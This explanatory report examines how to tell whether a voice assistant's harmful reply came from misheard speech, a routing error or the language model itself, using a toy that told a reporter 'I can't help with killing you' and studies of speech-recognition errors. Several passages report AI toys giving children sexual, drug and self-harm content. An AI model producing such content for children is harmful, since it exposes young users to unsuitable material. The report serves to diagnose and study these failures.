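# Misrecognition or Model Misbehaviour: Finding the Cause When an AI Assistant Says Something Harmful

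## How an assistant produces a reply, and why the source of a harmful one is hard to see

A voice assistant is a computer system that answers spoken requests aloud. Smart speakers and phones contain one, chatbots offer one as a "voice mode", and toymakers now put them inside plush animals. Many assistants combine separate components, often from different companies. One component turns sound into words, another decides what kind of request it is, and another composes an answer. When an assistant says something harmful, any of these components may be at fault, but the listener hears only the final reply. Attribution means finding the failure point, the stage at which the reply went wrong.

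A BBC test published in early November 2026 shows the difficulty. In *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*, Stan (2026) reports that a BBC Wales reporter asked My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy sold online for children as young as three, how babies are made. Gach (2026) gives the turns in order in *AI Stuffy Says ‘I Can’t Help With Killing You’ Completely Unprompted*. The toy explained plainly enough where babies come from and what sperm is, and added some advice about "leaking fluid from the body", which does not seem to answer anything the reporter had asked. When she asked what happens when sperm meets egg, it declined to go into "explicit sexual details". The reporter then asked what "sexual" meant, a word the toy had introduced.

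"I'm really sorry you're feeling this way," the toy replied. "I can't help with killing you." It advised her to call the emergency services and stay away from anything she could use to hurt herself. She said she had not mentioned self-harm, and the toy apologised.

In Stan's account the toy "appeared to mishear her", but that is a guess made without access to the toy's internal workings. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, industry insiders and companies it thought might be the manufacturer, but never found out who makes it, so it could not ask the maker for an explanation.

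### One request, stage by stage

Nobody has published the design of My Baby Bunny, but the general sequence is well known. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a "chained" design with three parts: speech-to-text, the agent that works out an answer, and text-to-speech. Such a chain, in which a language model reads what a speech-recognition component has written, is a cascade. Splitting it more finely gives seven stages, though real products merge some and skip others. The reporter's question, "What does sexual mean?", would pass through them like this:

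1. Wake detection. Sound from the microphone goes in, and a decision to start listening comes out. Apple's *Hey Siri*, an article on the iPhone's trigger phrase, describes a detector that scores the incoming sound and wakes the assistant if the score is high enough. Toys vary. Some wake when a child shakes them, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's technology, reports that some are always listening.
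2. The recogniser. Recorded speech goes in and a transcript comes out, often with a confidence score, which is the component's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The transcript is what the recogniser produced, which may differ from what the reporter said. In a cascade no later stage has the sound to check it against. (Some newer assistants use a direct-audio model, which takes in sound itself and passes no written transcript along.)
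3. Intent or model routing. The transcript goes in, and out comes an intent: the category of action or answer that the request calls for. Playing a song, switching off, reading out a fixed safety message and passing the question to a language model are all possible intents. This stage may also choose which model or server gets the request.
4. Added instructions and retrieved text. The transcript goes in again and a much longer text, the prompt, comes out. ToyTalk, an experimental system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), supplies its model with the 12 most recent messages and a machine-written summary of everything earlier, and can add passages from stored documents. In a design like that, the reporter's four words would have arrived with a whole conversation about sperm and eggs attached.
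5. The generative model. The prompt goes in, and a written reply comes out.
6. The safety filter. The draft reply goes in, and either the same text or a substitute comes out. *Lilo* (2026), which presents a system for children to practise difficult online conversations, includes a layer of this kind that intercepts harmful language in real time. A filter can also sit earlier: OpenAI's guide suggests running policy checks on the transcript before the agent responds, and generating speech only once there is an approved answer.
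7. Speech output. Text goes in and sound comes out.

From outside, a failure at one of these stages can look much like a failure at another. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three toys from the American company Curio. One boy tried to end the conversation with "Go to bed", then with several variations, and complained afterwards that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The adults in the room knew that the toys required one fixed phrase, "go to sleep", so mishearing was probably not the problem. In another group, a girl asked for a story and got either silence or "What would you like to do today?". Dangol and colleagues note that neither response showed whether the toy was awake, listening or able to answer. She shook it, asked again, and concluded that it did not work. The researchers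 could compare their video with conversation logs from the toy's companion app, whereas the BBC had only what the toy said aloud.

### Misrecognition, routing error and model misbehaviour

Misrecognition is any failure to take in what the user said. It includes wrong, missing and invented words, as well as false wakes, in which a device starts listening although nobody addressed it. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken factual questions in Telugu, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar. The language model correctly answered "fungus" when given the right text, but answered "heat" when given the faulty transcript. Across the benchmark, the recogniser's transcripts made the answers worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports a similar error in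 a spoken command. When the speech was mixed with fairly loud noise, "Heat down" became "Feet down", and the cascade then picked the wrong object and the wrong action. In both examples, the language model did something fairly reasonable with the text it had.

A routing error happens when a correctly recognised request goes to the wrong intent, tool, content source, model or server. The boy's "Go to bed" looks like one, if the recogniser got the words right, because the assistant treated a request to switch off as part of the conversation.

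Model misbehaviour is a harmful reply that the generative model composed even though its input, routing and instructions were correct. If a toymaker's instructions encouraged the reply, or a retrieved document contained it, the fault lies in the material given to the model and needs separate treatment.

Mishearing does not explain many of the best-known toy scandals. Futurism describes tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in which an AI rabbit made by Alilo defined "kink" when asked and brought up new sexual concepts on its own. A correct definition is good evidence that the recogniser caught the word. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports on tests by Common Sense Media in which 27% of responses were unsuitable for children, including material on drugs and self-harm. Such a percentage counts harmful replies regardless of cause, so anyone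 using it to measure how badly the models behave would first have to compare each reply with what the tester had said.

The reply from My Baby Bunny is harder to place, because it does not fit the question.

### What could have produced the reply

The recogniser may have got a word wrong. "Sexual", for instance, begins and ends with the same sounds as "suicidal", though without the transcript any candidate is speculation. If the model received a sentence about suicide, sympathy and emergency advice would be a sensible response to something the reporter never said. Two details favour this explanation. Gach mentions that the toy was prone to misunderstandings throughout the test, and "I can't help with killing you" is an odd phrase that makes most sense as an answer to a transcript containing something like "kill me". However, the accounts disagree on which question came before the reply. TechRadar's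 *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* also describes the toy as "apparently mishearing", but says that the reporter had asked how babies were made. This disagreement would have to be settled before anyone could work out which word the recogniser confused.

A correct transcript could also have triggered a crisis script. Designers of a children's product have good reason to include fixed responses for abuse, self-harm and other emergencies, and the rule or classifier that selects among them can select the wrong one. The toy had refused to give sexual details one turn earlier, so some part of the system may already have been treating the conversation as sensitive. If "sexual" then triggered the self-harm message instead of something like a suggestion to ask a parent, this was a routing error. The emergency advice in the second half of the reply reads like standard wording, but it is hard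 to imagine anyone leaving the first half, "I can't help with killing you", in a script for small children.

The generative model may instead have composed the whole message from a correct transcript. Its context included a conversation about bodies, the refusal it had just given, and perhaps an instruction to watch for distress, and it may have produced the kind of message that often follows a refusal on a dangerous subject. The Alilo rabbit shows that toys built on language models do raise unsuitable subjects unprompted, but the reported examples stayed close to the topic under discussion. Going from a vocabulary question to suicide is a much larger jump.

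These explanations can also combine. A misheard word might have triggered a script, or a slightly garbled transcript might have led a badly instructed model to give a crisis reply that a better-instructed one would have avoided. From the published details, the problem seems most likely to have started with a misheard word, but that judgement rests on one strange pronoun and some second-hand remarks about the toy's general performance. The apology is almost no help in finding the cause, since a language model will readily apologise to a user who complains, whatever went wrong.

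### Why the cause matters

For some purposes, the source of a harmful reply does not matter. A three-year-old who hears a toy talk about killing is exposed to it whichever component failed. Retailers can also act without knowing the cause. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed chatbot toys from at least eight brands after campaigners wrote to it in November 2026.

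Anyone who wants to fix a product, or to know whether another one has the same fault, needs to know which stage failed. A misheard word calls for a better recogniser or microphone, or for a toy that asks the child to repeat the question when the sound was unclear. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that failing to hear clearly and failing to understand also need different recovery strategies, and that confidence scores typically cannot tell the two apart or detect words that the recogniser dropped. A badly chosen crisis script calls for new routing rules, while model misbehaviour calls for a different model, more training or a stricter filter. Work on the wrong stage can leave the fault in place. A new language model that receives the same false transcript may well give the same emergency advice, and a filter for dangerous content might let it through because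 a crisis message is written to be safe.

The stages may also belong to different companies. ToyTalk leaves speech recognition and speech output to the user's web browser, so whoever supplies the browser's speech service would be responsible for a misheard word. With commercial toys, it can be unclear whose model is inside. The web address of one listing for My Baby Bunny contains the words "chatgpt-powered", but this is weak evidence because it is the seller's description. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, recounts what happened after PIRG found that a teddy bear from the company FoloToy discussed sexual fetishes and gave advice on finding pills. OpenAI, whose model powered the bear, said it had cut FoloToy off. FoloToy later still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and OpenAI said the ban was still in force. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or it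 may have been using a new account under another name or running one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. OpenAI has also said that toymakers who use its models are responsible for keeping minors safe. If a model composes something harmful for a child, the toymaker can therefore blame the model while the model's supplier blames the toymaker.

How a harmful reply recurs depends on its source. A misheard word tends to return with the conditions that caused it, such as background noise or a small child's pronunciation, but the next mistake may produce nonsense instead of anything frightening. A fixed routing rule will misfire whenever the same words come up, so the fault is easy to reproduce and fairly easy to remove. A generative model usually varies its wording from one run to the next, so a harmful reply may appear once in a hundred attempts. It may also turn up in another product built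 on the same model.

Because the cause matters so much, people have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. "It misheard" is a convenient excuse for a manufacturer because it makes the reply sound like an acoustic accident and leaves out the decision to let a toy for three-year-olds act on a doubtful transcript without asking the child to repeat it. "The AI went rogue" is a convenient headline. Stan's headline calls the reply "unprompted", though the article says the toy appeared to mishear, and Gach's says "Completely Unprompted", though the prompts are listed below it. If the recogniser did transcribe something about killing, the model received a prompt containing words the reporter hadn't said.

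## Mishearing: wrong words, invented words and false wakes

A transcript can contain words that nobody spoke because a recogniser does not convert sounds into letters one at a time. It searches for the most probable sentence given the recording. If A is the sound and W is a candidate transcript, the recogniser looks for the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of those words given that sound. By Bayes' rule, the same W also gives the highest value of

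P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words. The second, the language prior, measures how likely those words are to occur, whatever is in the recording. Without a prior, a recogniser could not choose between "their" and "there", which sound identical.

The prior can also outweigh the sound. Suppose a child says "crab" in a noisy room, and the recording fits "crab" better than "crap" by 3 to 2. If "crap" is twice as common in the text the recogniser learned from, "crab" scores 3 × 1 = 3 and "crap" scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the recogniser picks the wrong word. These numbers are made up, but this kind of bias does occur. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) found that the language model BERT rated "porn" a likelier ending than "corn" for "I love ___".

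Older recognisers calculated the two factors with separate models. Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI that many products use, has a single network, and the part that writes the text is a language model that also takes sound as input. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the sound carries little evidence, Whisper relies on the prior and still produces fluent text. Mistakes are hard to spot because a recogniser with a strong prior fills the gaps with plausible words, and nothing in the transcript marks them as guesses.

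Two by-products of the search are useful to an investigator. Many recognisers keep several candidate transcripts as they work, and some can output these as a ranked list, called an n-best list. "Crab" might well be second on it. Recognisers can also turn their probabilities into confidence scores for single words or whole transcripts. Ideally, words with a score of 0.9 would be right nine times in ten, but this may not hold for speech unlike the speech the developers tested.

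Misrecognition covers three main faults. In a substitution, the transcript has a wrong word in place of the right one. In an invention, it contains words that match no speech, often during silence or noise. In a false wake, the assistant activates when nobody has addressed it, though the transcript of what it then hears may be accurate.

### Wrong words

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate:

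(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "turn off the oven" and the transcript reads "turn on the oven", one of the four words is wrong, an error rate of 25%. The transcript "turn off an oven" has the same error rate but would do no harm.

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They ran 594 spoken requests through three recognisers and passed the transcripts to a language model. The model had to call the right software tool with the right settings, or decide that no tool was needed. It chose the right action 82.3% of the time when given the correct text, but 71.9% to 74.9% of the time when given the recognisers' transcripts, although their word error rates were only 6.3% to 8.1%.

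They then took 210 of the requests and changed one word at a time, so that every altered transcript had the same number of errors:

| Kind of word changed | Correct actions lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 |
| Number | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Word that signals the intent | 12.4 |
| Other detail the tool needs | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Anything else | 1.4 |

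A second language model gave the same ranking. Both models were fairly small and the speech was synthetic, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial assistant. But a more capable model would not necessarily do better on the worst cases, because "set the temperature to 32" is a reasonable request and nothing in it shows that the speaker said 22.

These errors can also look like faults in other parts of the system. In 216 cases, a changed word turned a correct action into an incorrect one. In 42 of these, the model called the wrong tool, and in 17 it either called a tool when it shouldn't have or failed to call one when it should have. Someone who looked only at the chosen tool would probably report a routing error.

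Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested whether a better language model makes up for a bad transcript. They added increasing noise to 1,500 spoken questions and gave the transcripts to four models, along with a passage containing the answer. In one transcript, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty". The models differed considerably in overall ability, yet each kept about 96% of its original score in mild noise and about 67% in the worst noise. Jung and Choi also tried warning the models that the question might contain recognition errors and that they should infer what the speaker meant. The warning made one of the smaller models noticeably worse and changed almost nothing for the two largest, because most of the information is gone once the transcript has lost a word like "Qing".

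A model may also act on a transcript that is plainly wrong. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a test of language models as in-car assistants, one transcript came out as a Welsh sentence, and the system still issued an "exit" action.

### Invented words

"Crab" and "crap" sound alike, so anyone who hears the recording can see how one was mistaken for the other. The recording doesn't explain invented words, which Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define as fluent, coherent output that is entirely disconnected from the input.

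The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because it tested Whisper as it stood in 2023. It used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they hand-checked the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the real speech. They found invented text in 187 segments (1.4%), which is probably an undercount because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

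Of the 312 transcripts with invented passages, 38% contained something harmful: violence or sexual innuendo, made-up names or illnesses, or text that seemed to come from a broadcaster or website. One speaker said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly but added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

This pattern could also explain the reply from My Baby Bunny. The toy's recogniser may have transcribed the whole question correctly, including the word "sexual", and then added a few words about killing during the pause that followed. There is no direct evidence for this, but an investigator who looked only for words that sound like "sexual" would miss the possibility.

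When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text in only 12 of them. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was somewhat biased against Whisper, because the researchers had chosen those segments for Whisper's failures on them. Newer recognisers do invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which tests recognisers on noise that should produce an empty transcript, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%.

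Whisper invents words much more often when a recording contains no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested a later version on 301,317 clips of noises, silence and other non-speech sound, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for about 35% of the inventions, presumably because Whisper learned from online videos. Most of the common phrases were harmless, but a few of the rarer ones were obscene threats.

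Rates like this depend heavily on what the researchers count. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output and got 99.97% for the same version of Whisper on a collection of city noises, but more than half of those transcripts were just the word "so". Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, used the same collection, discarded whatever Whisper's built-in filter rejected as non-speech, and got 76.08%. An assistant that receives a stray "so" may just ask what the user wants, so the share of inventions longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) is more relevant to harmful replies. Wang and colleagues put that share at 8.5%.

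A strong prior seems to be an important part of the cause. Wang and colleagues ran the same noises through a recogniser of a different design, which does not generate text the way a language model does, and it produced output for only 13.52% of them. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disconnected the text from the audio in two recognisers from outside the Whisper family by bypassing the last sound-processing block. Both produced garbled or repetitive output, and none of the 354 outputs the researchers judged was a fluent invention. Losing the connection to the audio may therefore not be enough to make a recogniser produce a believable sentence.

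The simplest remedy is a separate detector that removes non-speech before the recogniser runs. In a test by Barański and colleagues, on speech with noise added before or after it, a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detectable invented text from 21.3% to 0.2%. But Wang and colleagues report that a later version of the same detector classified only 61% of clips correctly in another collection of noises.

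Several groups have tried to change the recogniser itself:

- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared Whisper's internal activity on noises that triggered inventions with its activity on noises that did not, and subtracted the difference while it ran. Inventions fell from an average of 31.31% to 2.44%, or to 3.74% with a gentler setting that discarded less real speech. Even the gentler setting rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of genuine speech, depending on the model and test.
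- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used a related method and reduced the rate for the largest Whisper model from 86.88% to 27.33%.
- Zolkepli retrained Whisper on non-speech audio together with synthetic speech that really does contain phrases like "thank you for watching". On 42 clips of room tone, the share with invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%. On a harder set of real recordings without voices it fell only from 99.9% to 47.8%.

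Zolkepli included the spoken phrases because a model retrained without them can miss them when someone says them. Another group retrained Whisper with non-speech audio but without these phrases. Their version invented words on just 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but when a synthetic voice spoke such phrases, it recovered only 41.1% of them, against 69.8% for the original. A toymaker that reduces invented words this way could end up with a toy that misses a child's request for help.

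### False wakes

A device with a wake word constantly runs a small recogniser to detect it. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and found that its recogniser gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. The device woke and began sending audio to Amazon when the score was above 0.57. Scores from 0.1 to 0.57 counted as near misses, and the Echo sent nothing. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the device was playing music or handling a call. A more powerful recogniser on Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again and, if it didn't detect the word, stopped the recording within a second or two. Schönherr and colleagues collected more than 1,000 sounds that caused false wakes across 11 speakers from 8 manufacturers.

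Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to several smart speakers. The highest rate for any device during a single show was 0.95 false wakes per hour, from a Google speaker during *The West Wing*. Phrases like "I'm sorry" woke Apple's speaker, whose wake phrase is "Hey Siri". Most false wakes happened in fewer than a quarter of the repeat runs, so an investigator can't rule out a false wake just because the same device doesn't respond when the sound is replayed.

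Newer systems try to work out whether speech is meant for the device. The one in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) had a false trigger rate of 2.1% in ordinary conditions and 7.8% with a television on. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) adds a check after the recogniser produces its transcript. On a set containing only cases the existing system had got wrong, the check caught 39.88% of the unintended activations and accepted 70.32% of the genuine ones.

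False wakes have also cost companies money. *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that users sued Google over recordings that began when its assistant mistook other words for "Hey Google". Google denied wrongdoing. In late August, *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (Weaver, 2026) still described the settlement as proposed. Apple agreed to a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

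A false wake can be the first in a chain of errors. In 2018 a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded them at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees, who phoned to warn them. They had been talking about hardwood floors. According to Amazon's explanation, which HotHardware's *Amazon Gives Convoluted Explanation For Alexa Recording Then Forwarding Private Conversation* quotes in full, the device misheard background conversation four times:

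1. It took a word for "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It took what followed for a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It took more conversation for a name in the contact list, and asked whether that name was right.
4. It took something else for "right", and sent the recording.

Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but each error probably made the next one more likely. After the device asked for a name, it matched whatever it picked up against a contact list, and after it asked for confirmation, it listened for something close to yes or no. The spoken questions were meant to catch such errors, but WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* says the couple did not know the device was listening, so they had no reason to answer.

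Every later step was correct given the transcript. If the transcript contains "send message", a contact's name and "right", the device should send the message. Both reports rely on Amazon's statement for what happened inside the device.

### Who is misheard most

Recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than others, and children are a particular concern because of the toys. Ramesh and colleagues collected about 7,000 videos from 24 popular children's YouTube channels and examined transcripts by Google and Amazon. Nearly one video in ten had a highly inappropriate word in at least one transcript. For example, "beach towel" became "bitch towel", and "strong and brave like Heracles" became "strong and rape like Heracles". Two people listened to a sample of 100 such passages and heard none of the inappropriate words in the audio. Some videos without speech also received transcripts,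 a few of which contained hateful language.

The likely causes included children's speech, baby talk, background music, songs and speakers with English as a second language. The study did not compare error rates for children and adults, so it cannot show how much worse recognition is for children. It does show that speech recognition can turn ordinary children's content into text that a safety filter would treat as abuse. A toy that received "strong and rape like Heracles" might well respond with a crisis message.

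Koenecke and colleagues found inventions in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers, and the gap remained when they matched the two groups on age, education and other characteristics. Pauses probably explain much of the gap. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the others, and segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce inventions. Small children also pause a lot when they talk, though the study did not include any.

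Accent and language also make a large difference. In Zolkepli's tests, the current large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks and 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which people often switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence. Some of that gap must come from recording quality, since audiobooks are about the easiest material to transcribe. Dubois and colleagues found that unclear or foreign speech also causes more false wakes. In their tests, *Narcos* caused the most per word of dialogue, mainly because of its Spanish and its poorly pronounced English.

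The error rate also depends on the recogniser. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) transcribed synthetic conversations containing unsafe content with a large and a small version of Whisper. The small version made more errors, sometimes nearly three times as many, and both had more trouble with certain kinds of unsafe content. A cheap toy that runs a small recogniser may therefore make the most errors in the conversations where they are most dangerous.

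### Testing for a mishearing

If anyone kept the recording, the obvious test is to compare it with the transcript. The listeners, ideally two or three, should write down what they hear without knowing what the device transcribed or how it replied, because people who have just read "kill me" are quite likely to hear it in an unclear recording. Understanding a child's speech may require someone who knows the child, although a parent who knows about the incident is no longer a blind listener.

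The recording should be exactly what the recogniser received, including any silence at either end, because an edited clip may produce a perfect transcript even though the original did not. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 noises to different lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty.

Running the audio through other recognisers can help show whether the toy misheard. If three of them write "What does sexual mean?" and the toy's transcript mentions killing, the toy's recogniser is almost certainly at fault. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, the counts of the worst words total 813 for Amazon's recogniser and 57 for Google's, so a comparison would have exposed most of Amazon's errors, though part of the gap may exist because caption services sometimes mask swear words. Agreement is weaker evidence, because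 some recognisers are not independent of each other. Zolkepli points out that developers trained several newer ones on Whisper's transcripts, and argues that these can pick up Whisper's tendency to invent text.

Running the original recogniser several times also helps, because an invented passage may change from run to run, as in the work of Koenecke and colleagues. A passage that stays the same may still be invented.

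The runner-up list shows how close the decision was. If the correct words are second, just behind the wrong ones, the sound was ambiguous and the prior may have decided the result. If the correct words are missing, the recogniser may still be at fault, because the list is usually short and full of near-identical sentences. When the recogniser invents words, every entry may be made up.

A high confidence score does not rule out a recognition error either. The score comes from the same probabilities that produced the transcript, including the prior, so a common phrase can score well on weak acoustic evidence. Ramesh and colleagues found that Amazon's recogniser gave high confidence to many of the inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. Whisper's estimate of whether a recording contains speech has a similar weakness because, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala explain, it comes from the same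 part of the network that generates the text. A low confidence score is more informative, as a reason to check the audio. Even a proven mishearing may not have caused the reply, because the model might have said the same thing in response to the correct words. Checking this requires replaying the request with a corrected transcript.

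## Models that take in and produce sound without a written transcript

Comparing a recording with its transcript shows what an assistant misheard only if the assistant acted on that transcript, which a direct-audio model does not do. The largest chatbots now use such models for speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) names GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version as ChatGPT's default voice models, and Google's *Live API capabilities guide* recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for most voice agents. Other companies can build on Google's model and, since September, on OpenAI's (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

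In a typical design, an encoder cuts the recording into short slices and turns each slice into a vector, a long list of numbers. A connector then converts these vectors into the kind the language model normally receives for written words. The language model processes them together with its instructions and the earlier conversation. It then produces text or, if it speaks, units of sound that a decoder turns into a voice.

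No step in this process produces a transcript such as "What does sexual mean?". A developer could store the vectors, but nobody can read them as a sentence. The log can therefore show the input sound and the reply, but not what words the model took the sound to be.

GPT-Live-1 is a partial exception. It passes harder questions to a second model, GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while that model works, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. If the handover is in writing, a log of it would show how the voice model had understood the question. A three-year-old's question would probably not be hard enough to trigger a handover.

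### The transcript on the screen

Many of these products still show users a transcript of what they said. OpenAI's developer reference, *Realtime*, says that a separate recogniser produces this transcript, which may differ from the model's interpretation, and that developers should treat it as "a rough guide". The recogniser runs alongside the model, so the transcript can arrive after the reply. Google's *Live API* reference says only that the service sends the transcript independently of its other messages, in no guaranteed order. It also describes a "smart" mode that deliberately alters the transcript by removing false starts and tidying the grammar.

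The transcript can differ greatly from what the model understood. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Sathurshanath describes saying "My wifi doesn't work" to a voice agent. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded correctly to the wifi problem. Another developer in the thread reports the same issue with Gemini 3.8 Live. On a different forum, Royi asked in *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding* how to save the transcript that the model uses. The answer was that the model works on the audio and does not make a transcript.

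An investigator who relies on the displayed transcript can wrongly blame misrecognition or wrongly rule it out. If the model had insulted the man with the broken wifi, the transcript would have suggested a misrecognition that never happened. And if My Baby Bunny contains a direct-audio model, a perfect transcript of the reporter's question would show only that a separate recogniser got the words right, not that the model did.

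Developers can get better evidence by asking the same model for a word-for-word transcript. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes how to do this. In its example, a separate speech recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the model correctly understood "auto accident". But the request runs the model a second time with different instructions, so the transcript may not repeat a mistake from the first run. If the model also gets the earlier conversation, it may use that context to correct the word it first got wrong.

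A developer in the Gemini thread had more success making the model pass the user's request to a software tool. The model writes this text as it acts, so it's closer to what the model took in, but it can be a paraphrase. It also exists only if somebody set up the tool before the incident.

The audio itself is the safest record to keep. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the user's audio after noise removal and speech detection, and this version matters because either step could remove part of a word. Developers can also set the service to respond after a period of silence. The service then gives the model the apparently silent audio, and the model may answer speech that was too faint for the speech detector. Someone in the room could easily think the assistant had spoken unprompted, but the service reports a timeout event that would explain the response.

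A voice model can also mishear a user by cutting a sentence short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* says the company's earlier voice models could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of the user's turn, in which case the model would answer half a sentence. GPT-Live listens continuously and does not wait for a turn to end, which should make this error rarer but also makes it harder to tell which stretch of sound a reply was answering.

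### Do these models transcribe internally?

A direct-audio model might still form something like a transcript internally. If so, it would probably make many of the same mistakes as a cascade, and an investigator could use a cascade as a stand-in. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested this idea on four models.

A direct-audio model and a cascade may disagree just because they contain different language models. Billa therefore built a matched cascade for each of the three models with public weights, using Whisper and the same language model that the direct-audio model contains. Ultravox, for example, contains Llama 3.1, so it was compared with Whisper followed by Llama 3.1. The fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is closed and had no matched cascade.

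The hypothesis applies to tasks where the words are enough. In the notation of information theory, the condition is

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer: once the transcript is known, the audio adds almost no information about the answer. In such tasks the two systems should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Billa used news topics, sentiment and common-sense questions, all read by synthetic voices, and added emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue, where tone should matter.

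Cohen's kappa measures how often two systems agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Ultravox and a cascade with a matching language model reached 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. When the cascade used a different language model, kappa on common-sense questions fell to 0.65.

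When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The transcription was correct in 81% of these shared errors. For example, both systems classified a story about iTunes selling a charity single as business instead of technology. The rest came from transcription errors, as in a common-sense question where "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante" and both systems missed the clue that pointed to Canada.

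The 81% figure shows that a system can recognise every word and still fail, but it is a limited guide to other errors. Ultravox writes no transcript, so the correct one must be the cascade's. We can only infer that Ultravox took in the same words, though this is reasonable given how closely the two systems agree. The share also depends on the task. On sentiment, where losing a "not" can reverse the answer, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

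Qwen2-Audio behaved differently from Ultravox. Its kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks where words are enough, and on sentiment it agreed less with that cascade than with a mismatched one. On sarcasm, kappa was 0.05, but Qwen2-Audio was right only 52.8% of the time, so its different approach was no better. A cascade would be a decent stand-in for Ultravox but a poor one for Qwen2-Audio, and no one could have known this without testing.

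The designs' results differed more when Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speaker. The main Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini went from 2 points ahead of that cascade to 5.6 points behind it.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* found nearly the opposite with newer models that its researchers had retrained on written commands. In equally loud babble, the larger direct-audio model got 55.3% of one set of smart-home commands right, compared with 44.8% for the cascade. When someone asked whether it would rain on Monday, the recogniser transcribed the question as "Is it going straight on Monday?" The cascade classified it as a question about transport, while the direct-audio model classified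 it correctly as one about the weather. The studies differ in models, tasks and training, so neither result establishes how well a particular product will perform in a noisy playroom.

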